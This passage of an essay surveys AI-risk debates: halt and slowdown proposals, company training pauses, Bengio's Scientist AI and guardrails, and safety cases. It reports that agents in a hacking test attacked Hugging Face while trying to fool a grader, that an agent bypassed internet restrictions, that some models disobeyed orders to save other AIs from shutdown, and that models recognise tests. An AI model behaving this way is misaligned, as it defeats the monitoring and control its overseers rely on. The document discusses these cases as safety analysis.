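The unfeeling successors are a difficulty for Hanson because he defines descendants by their behaviour, so a machine that laughs at jokes without finding anything funny would qualify. Barnett has a similar difficulty if he counts preferences that nobody feels. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. A trillion unfeeling machines with that preference would all have it satisfied, and it is hard to see why that would be worth anything.

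Now suppose that nobody is killed, but people choose to have fewer children in each generation until no humans are left, and happy machines carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to killing no longer applies, and Barnett has even less reason for regret than before. Many people would still find this ending sad, which means they value the continuation of humanity itself, much as Ord does when he says that extinction would break a chain of 10,000 generations.

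## What do advocates of a halt or a slowdown ask for?

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to stop pursuing superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Other safety advocates would accept a wait of a few months between models, or an international effort to work out how to slow down. The proposals differ in what would stop, who would enforce it and what would allow the work to restart.

### A worldwide ban

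In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed plan for a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, potentially for decades.

The coalition would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some companies have already exceeded the upper limit. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation to train. People could keep using existing systems, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised AI such as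 self-driving cars.

A limit on computation wouldn't work for long by itself. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little for anyone to monitor. So the agreement would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so inspectors could interview them and rely partly on whistleblowers.

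A council, initially made up of the US and China, would govern the agreement. Police and intelligence agencies would track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of them (at 2025 prices) outside a monitored facility. If a country refused to cooperate, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, then try other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. This wording is vaguer than Yudkowsky's TIME essay, which mentions airstrikes, but it doesn't rule them out.

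Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting the ban. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have spent years solving problems, and that experts should agree their methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest that governments should first have strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, so their case doesn't depend on MIRI's own forecast of catastrophe, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats. Their main argument doesn't mention children or later generations. Yudkowsky and Soares published similar treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's preamble opens with alarm at "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The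 second half of that phrase resembles Ord's broken chain of generations, but it doesn't single out children the way Yudkowsky did when he wrote about Nina.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

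The statement's prohibition wouldn't apply to ordinary AI tools. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce it, or when developing a powerful model would count as developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues offer their agreement as one way to fill in those details.

The first condition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build. The prohibition stays while researchers such as Bengio and LeCun disagree about the danger, because there is no consensus. The second condition addresses Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the public. The organisers' own polling found 64% support for the statement and 5% for the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But "public buy-in" leaves out children too young to have a say, and the statement mentions neither them nor people not yet born. The Future of Life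 Institute introduced the statement with a list of other worries, including unemployment, lost freedom and human extinction.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to keep training more capable models, but more slowly. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

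He proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
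3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, which start with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and end with a full pause.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He now wants a US law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limits how fast AI can improve itself. A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build the next, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Work could then resume without scientific consensus or a public vote. He calls stopping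 or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with a series of escalating steps that ends in a full pause.

MIRI and Amodei disagree about when to learn how to make AI safe. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. Once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains its successors. They also consider relying on AI to do the alignment research an irresponsible gamble, since an early system might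 be too weak to help or might itself be misaligned.

Bengio's grandson made him more cautious about AI. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down, and neither mentions children. He discusses his family earlier in the essay, when he gives a reason to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago.

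Other company heads quickly supported Amodei's September essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would delay releases while the models kept improving inside the companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

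In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", getting every company to copy them won't be enough.

### The employees' letter

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July ask for the least. They want the US to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). This wouldn't stop any development now, so there is no halt yet to enforce or lift. The request doesn't mention children or later generations.

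The open letter's signatures matter more than its demand. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei also signed. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI responded that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to slow it. A company can say that and change nothing this year, but it would then find it harder to argue that nobody should ever build a way to slow development.

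### Would rivals stop too?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who would both do better by cooperating, but each gain by betraying the other. Two companies might both prefer a slow race to a fast one, yet each gains by speeding up, no matter what the other does.

Scher and colleagues want a global ban because they expect that if only some countries paused, others would catch up. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

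A slowdown might not need China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. For example, Chinese labs train on the answers of American models and copy methods that others have already shown to work. If following is worth six months of progress, and US companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

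This supports Amodei's case more than MIRI's. American companies can slow down and stay ahead, but if they stopped for decades, Chinese companies would overtake them even with no one to copy.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei wants American companies to slow down yet pull further ahead of China, partly by restricting China's access to chips. The article cites a mathematical model in which the laggard keeps racing while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with China could do more for a slowdown than withholding chips. The essay gives this idea only one sentence.

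### What governments have said

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He said "whoever wins AI wins", and later that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). In China, the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly, according to Alberto.

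The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel. It lets each government hear about the other's accidents, which might change how much each fears an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

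The White House also persuaded six large technology companies to sign an accord on outside auditors and internal controls. Amodei says its recommended steps are similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Can anyone check?

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The New Indian Express draws a lesson from this about speed limits on AI development. Amodei takes as his model the SALT agreements, which limited missiles that satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where an AI is answering everyday questions.

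Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI laboratories so they can see what happens there. They can do this in Anthropic's offices today, but it's much harder to imagine American evaluators with employee-like access to a Chinese laboratory.

MIRI's ban would be easier to check in one way, because inspectors would count chips rather than measure a rate of progress. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which few factories make. At first, inspectors would need to be on site to tell whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. Banned research is easier to hide than a data centre, and Scher and colleagues concede that they can't predict how well their measures would stop secret state projects. They admit leaders might one day have to choose between letting a covert project win and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence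 themselves.

### Could a halt make things worse?

A government that tracks chips, monitors training and questions researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the current race is more likely to end in tyranny, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. They would limit the risk of misuse with narrow legal powers and shared international control. Their comparison seems fair for someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but anyone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a dictatorship that is still far off.

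The halt might also end badly because existing chips would remain, so a country that broke the agreement could develop AI quickly and leave others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also take away the AI services people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a compromise.

Even an orderly end to a halt could be dangerous if governments waited thirty years and then rushed AI development. Developing AI gradually throughout that time might be safer. But governments able to enforce a thirty-year halt could presumably insist on a gradual restart, unless the political situation had changed by then.

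### What would patients lose?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right and a slowdown delays every cure by two years, the cures would arrive in 7 to 12 years. The sick girl in Bengio's car, who has ten years to live and would otherwise be cured in time, might then die before her cure arrives. If her cure depends on more capable general AI, a halt of several decades would almost certainly delay it until after her death.

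Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement would still allow specialised AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recently presented CellGemma, a model that predicts how human cells respond to possible treatments, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. Such tools might continue under the agreement, though Scher and colleagues admit that it gives up some benefits.

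Others reply that we have barely used the AI we already have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. It compares AI to electricity, which existed long before manufacturers redesigned their factories around it. This is a good answer to a company worried about productivity, but a weaker one to the girl's parents, because hospitals can't get a cure from today's models if only a better model could find it.

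### Who would profit?

Anthropic has a financial reason to like a slowdown. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság. The remaining $6.5 billion or so covered costs including training, research and free users. If every company trained less, Anthropic could save money without falling behind.

Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so the leading companies can earn more by selling the models they already have. She adds that new regulation could also hurt the open and Chinese models that undercut the leading companies' prices.

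Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The effect on company profits depends on the proposal. MIRI's ban would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from selling more capable general models while it lasted. Amodei's plan would let them keep selling their products and make it harder for anyone to leap ahead of them.

A profitable proposal can still be a good one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei partly answers this objection in his second essay, where he says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. But companies with this much money at stake will try to influence that law.

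### What have companies actually paused?

OpenAI has paused training more than once in 2026. Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced it to pause. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

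In September an agent got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic's November announcement was different because no accident prompted it. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, by at least six weeks to make the finished model harder to steal and better aligned. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. Smaller research runs continue. The main run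 is due to start in January, but Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that this is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before it went public. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

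*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Pausing for that long is a real commercial risk, but it adds very little safety unless the work goes unusually fast. If the safety risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, as in the earlier example, six weeks lowers it only to about 49.4%. The extra two years that Amodei hoped for in September would lower it to about 40%.

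## What would have to change in how AI is built and tested?

A six-week delay does little for safety if the company then trains its next model the same way as the last. Yoshua Bengio thinks the usual training method is the problem, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a replacement he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own.

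### Where do unwanted goals come from?

In pretraining, today's models learn to imitate people by predicting the next word in vast amounts of human writing. In reinforcement learning, companies then reward them for finishing tasks and giving answers that people rate highly. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Bengio told Pomeroy and Whiting that this is like raising a tiger cub, because you can choose the cub's experiences but can't tell whether the adult will be friendly.

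Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that nobody chose. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate people, who want to survive and to protect their friends, and it may pick up those drives. He told 80,000 Hours that some models have disobeyed instructions to save other AIs from shutdown, which is hard to explain as a way of earning rewards. In the second stage, a model may learn that flattery or cheating earns as much reward as honest work. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, was surprised that Bengio worries so much about imitation when companies are working so hard to build agents that pursue goals. The attack on Hugging Face fits Wiblin's concern better, since those agents were trying to fool a grader.

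### How would Scientist AI learn?

LawZero would use much the same text as other developers, but label it differently. Software would treat direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody said, with the speaker and date where possible. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the software would record only that the society wrote this, which is true whether or not the claim is.

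The model then learns to explain these records. For each claim, it has to estimate the probability that the claim is true and look for other reasons someone might make it. In his announcement of LawZero, Bengio compares this to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

Suppose a thousand people post that their town's tap water contains lead, and a mother wants to know whether they are right. Either the water contains lead or the posts are spreading a rumour. Using invented numbers, say that:

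- before any evidence, there is a 10% chance that the water contains lead;
- if it does, there is an 80% chance of seeing this many posts;
- if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that a rumour would produce them.

Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for lead and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a rumour. The chance of lead is now 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The posts are evidence of lead, but they don't prove it, even when a thousand people repeat the claim.

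Then a laboratory tests the water and finds no lead. If the test always passes clean water but misses lead a quarter of the time, the 0.08 shrinks to 0.02 and the 0.18 stays the same. The chance of lead falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10%. The mother might still buy bottled water until someone repeats the test. Answers like this are "calibrated" if about ten of every hundred claims that the system rates at 10% turn out to be true.

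This is Bayes' rule, and its result is called the "Bayesian posterior". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose starting probabilities that favour explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for everything people have written, so they would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, could write out possible explanations for the Predictor to weigh, and a user could read what an answer relied on.

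Wiblin pointed out that today's models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still absorb prejudices that most people share.

### Why wouldn't it try to change the world?

A forecaster can be right by understanding the future or by causing it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup, then throws the game. Bengio fears that an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could make its own predictions come true on a much larger scale. It might lie to people to get more computing power, or get rid of them because a world without people is easier to predict.

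Bengio's solution is to train the Predictor only on a fixed collection of past records. Engineers may not reward it for anything that happens after it gives an answer, or choose between two versions based on what their answers led to in the world. If an answer proves wrong, they can add that fact to the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary record. Bengio and his colleagues call this "consequence-invariance". The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers without having a goal of bringing them about.

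The rule would be hard on a business. A company that released two versions and kept the one its customers preferred would break it.

Some answers change the world even if the system has no goals. If voters trust the Predictor, they may elect whichever candidate it names, so whichever forecast it gives could come true. Bengio and his colleagues would have separate software choose between the possible forecasts, using written rules that outsiders can audit. That is better than basing the choice on a hidden preference, but whoever writes the rules would gain some power over elections.

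### How could it check other systems?

The Predictor would first serve as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere.

The Predictor would also check its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user that answer would lead to harm. The system returns "noprediction" instead of the number.

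The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system answers, *a*, with the chance if it stays silent, *s*. It withholds the answer if

ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] > *α*,

where *α* is a limit that somebody has to choose. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, a figure LawZero doesn't give, the toxin answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 and score about 3.75.

Bengio says society should decide how much risk to accept, but this formula makes a limit awkward to set because it measures how much an answer multiplies the odds of a disaster. An answer that raises the chance from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 multiplies the odds by ten, while one that raises it from 50% to 70% multiplies them by only 2.3. A limit between those two would block the first answer and allow the second, which adds far more risk. Designers could probably fix this by also limiting how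 many percentage points an answer may add.

A guardrail might have helped during the July test, since some of OpenAI's agents identified the attack as outside their task. But OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

A clever agent might also find harmful actions that a weaker guardrail would judge safe. Making the guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill. Wiblin believes Anthropic uses its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because weaker models did this worse. He thinks a monitor built differently, even a less intelligent one, might be less likely to be biased toward the agent.

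Bengio wants to eventually build agents from the Predictor itself. The software would estimate which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then take it. He would train the planner and the guardrail as one network, so that the planner doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The 2026 paper doesn't show that such an agent would be safe.

### How strong is the guarantee?

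Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Predictor trained in this way would be "astronomically unlikely" to achieve a difficult and harmful goal. The formal result behind this says that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here a "dangerous" Predictor is one that, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of some serious harm above a set limit. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors at any one level of training error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at every level of error, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

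Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many wrong answers that support each other. A bookkeeper can easily write one wrong number by accident, but he won't accidentally write a hundred that all hide the same theft. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. They prove the inequality but only argue that the two numbers are small, and nobody has measured either.

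I think the weak point is that a single cause can produce many coordinated errors. A bookkeeper who wants money falsifies every entry for the same reason. If training happened to give the Predictor a hidden goal, its wrong answers might be just as consistent with each other. Bengio and his colleagues reply that this pattern would increase the training error, and that training doesn't favor it. But they accept that a network might encode beliefs it can't put into words, and these wouldn't appear in its explanations.

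Thorstad objects to Turner's theorem on the grounds that counting possible values tells us little about actual ones. The same objection applies here, although this count is meant to reassure us. The factor *C* allows for this by measuring how far training favours dangerous systems, so the guarantee is only as reliable as our estimate of *C*.

The result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or several Predictors affecting one another. Its standard for danger is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so it can't protect anyone from a hazard the data doesn't reveal.

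LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, but a more accurate Predictor could also be more useful to a poisoner or a dictator. Bengio recognises this risk and, now that he sees a way to keep control of AI, thinks a worldwide dictatorship is probably the more likely disaster. He wants a coalition of countries to promise to build AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that twenty governments could also unite to oppress everyone else.

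### Has anyone built it?

LawZero had no working Scientist AI when Bengio gave the interview. It had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and he expected hundreds of millions more, mainly from governments. He thinks that is enough for a proof of concept, but a full-scale model would cost billions. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the data-labeling software but does not give a finished algorithm.

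Bengio plans two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would give a large existing model extra training and see whether it deceives people less. The second is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch.

The team has found it hard to tell whether Scientist AI training makes a model less capable, because most of the freely available models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little extra training on anything. Bengio suspects their developers had trained them to do well on those tests.

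Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in the idea if, as Bengio believes, it might produce more capable models. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies focused only on small improvements to their current method.

Wiblin also doubted whether a system could tell facts from claims in politics or psychology if it had learned the difference mostly from mathematics, computing and science. Bengio replied that if it couldn't, it would give uncertain answers. Such answers would be honest, but a guardrail that was unsure about everything involving people would have to block most of what an agent does or let it take risks that nobody understands.

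Many safety researchers would rather improve the current method. Wiblin noted that if their improvements cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect replacement would then remove only the last 10 percentage points. Bengio wants people to try both, which seems right because the replacement has no working model and improving the current method doesn't guarantee safety.

### Is there a science of safe AI?

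The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that nobody can yet say how safe any advanced AI system is. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues write that developers fix known faults but lack theories that would predict new ones. People built good bridges before they understood metal fatigue, but they learned partly from bridges that fell. Yudkowsky thinks people won't be able to learn from failures in this way with superintelligence.

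Janků and his co-authors show what is missing by borrowing a method from car safety that rates a failure by how bad it would be, how likely it is and how much control the user would have. A failure of advanced AI could be extremely bad. Nobody can estimate its likelihood with confidence, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will do from the billions of numbers inside it. There is also no standard measure of how much control the user would have.

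They also want safety requirements to depend on what a system can do rather than what its maker sells it for. A drone sold for family photos should face military scrutiny if it can carry a heavy payload. The same AI model can correct a child's spelling and help someone else design an aircraft, so a rule for school software would not cover most of what the model can do.

The usual safety methods don't fill these gaps. Rewarding a model for answers that people like can hide its dangerous abilities but doesn't remove them, and anyone with a copy of the model can easily undo the training. Tests can show that a model will do something dangerous, but a model may pass because it recognised the test. LawZero found that several models could tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use similar clues to work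 out that it is in training.

According to Janků and colleagues, a science of safe AI would need theories that predict failures, agreed measures of risk and control, and assessments that continue as systems change. It would also need much more money. They say spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance in nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, while AI safety gets a fraction of what companies spend on making models more capable. They want governments to fund independent research, set standards and hold companies accountable, because they don't expect the industry to do it voluntarily.

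Their report describes Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, as recent, so it can't take account of LawZero's 2026 paper. That paper attempts the kind of theory they ask for, because it tries to predict from the training method whether a system will be dangerous.

### What is a safety case?

Janků and his co-authors recommend that AI developers adopt the safety case, a method already used in industries such as aerospace. In a safety case, a developer claims that a system is safe enough for a stated use, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. In a good one, the developer also states in advance what would defeat it.

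LawZero presents its 2026 paper as a safety case. OpenAI could have written a simpler one for the hacking test that led to July's attack. I invented the OpenAI column below, and the last entry for LawZero is my suggestion.

| Part | OpenAI's hacking test | LawZero's Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test can't harm anyone outside the company | Training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden goals |
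| Evidence | Each agent works alone in a sealed virtual computer | A mathematical proof, but no trained system |
| Argument | An agent that can't reach other computers can't attack them | Serious harm needs many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward |
| What would defeat it | Two agents exchange a message | A trained Predictor repeatedly understates the same danger |

The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May would have invalidated this case two months before the attack. A written condition would have made the warning harder to explain away, though it wouldn't have forced them to stop the test run.

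Janków's team describes four arguments that a safety case for AI can use. The developer moves to the next when the previous one no longer works:

1. The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. It is capable, but the developer's controls would stop it.
3. The controls might fail, but the system can be trusted not to cause one.
4. The system is too advanced for people to judge, but trustworthy AI advisers say it is safe.

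OpenAI's agents could break into a real company, so the first argument no longer applied to that kind of harm. The attack also showed that the second argument had failed. The third is difficult to make while models can recognise tests. The fourth requires an AI adviser that people already have good reason to trust, and Bengio hopes to build one.

A company that writes its own safety case has a reason to find it convincing, so somebody outside the company needs to check the case and have the power to reject it. The evaluators Amodei wants to embed in AI companies could check it, but they would still need a regulator to act on what they found.

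### Could any of this stop an unsafe system before training?

A company can test a model before releasing it. If it has to argue that the model is safe before training it, it has no model to test and can rely only on evidence from smaller models, the security of its laboratory and a theory of what its training method produces. LawZero's approach is attractive partly because outsiders could examine the theory before anyone trained the system.

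The timing of the check matters because a model can do damage long before its release, as one did in July. Bengio also worries that a deceptive model could hide flaws in the code of its successor. He asks companies not to let an AI they can't trust design the next one, and says that doing so would be the "most crazy, dangerous bet" they are on track to make.

Few existing commitments would take effect early enough. The pledge Anthropic dropped in February might have stopped a training run, but the White House accord can't force a company to stop anything. Under the law Amodei proposes, a regulator could block a model's release, but only after the model was built. His proposed limits on how fast AI can improve itself would apply earlier, but Congress hasn't passed them.

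A stronger law could require an approved safety case before any large training run. But if Janků and his co-authors are right, no company can yet write a convincing one for a system that might become superintelligent. A strict regulator would have to refuse every application for such a system until the science improved, which would be close to the ban MIRI wants.

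## How has long-term AI risk been presented to the public?

A regulator who refused every application to train a powerful AI system would need voters' support, but few voters will ever read a safety case. Safety advocates have spent more than a decade looking for simpler ways to explain the danger. Their early messages focused on the vast number of people who might live in the future, while a more recent one focuses on a filmmaker's baby.

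### Humanity's lost potential

Nick Bostrom brought AI risk to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). To show how much potential humanity would lose in an existential catastrophe, he estimated that the part of the universe we could reach would support at least 10^58 human lives if minds could run on computers. He illustrated this number by representing all the happiness in one life as a single teardrop of joy. The tears would fill Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

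*Superintelligence* describes a future that could hold 10^58 human lives, with a teardrop of joy representing the happiness of each one. Nobody can picture that many people, and the tears don't help much because they belong to no one in particular. Bostrom was also careful about who should accept his conclusion, calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". A reader who counts only people alive now could therefore read the whole book and reject this conclusion.

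Other passages don't depend on any view about people not yet born. Bostrom opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help build their nests and look after their young. Only one bad-tempered sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame an owl before they bring one home. Near the end, he compares humanity facing superintelligence to small children playing with a bomb. The children in that comparison represent everyone alive, including adults, whereas later messages describe actual children whom adults have put in danger.

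In 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He didn't mention the book's estimate that 10^58 future human lives could be at stake, and most campaigners since then have also left it out.

### Two messages from 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused its training.

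Most of the letter's argument is in four questions. Should we let machines flood us with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop minds that might eventually replace us? Should we "risk loss of control of our civilization"? These range from a problem readers could already see to one that has never happened, so nearly anyone could find a reason to sign. But the problems call for different remedies. A six-month pause on larger models would have done nothing about propaganda written with GPT-4, and it would have given researchers very little time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

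The letter's signatories also objected that "unelected tech leaders" were making these decisions, which is an argument about consent. Although the letter didn't invoke children, some critics read it as longtermist and accused its backers of distracting people from harm that AI was already doing.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies were building the technology.

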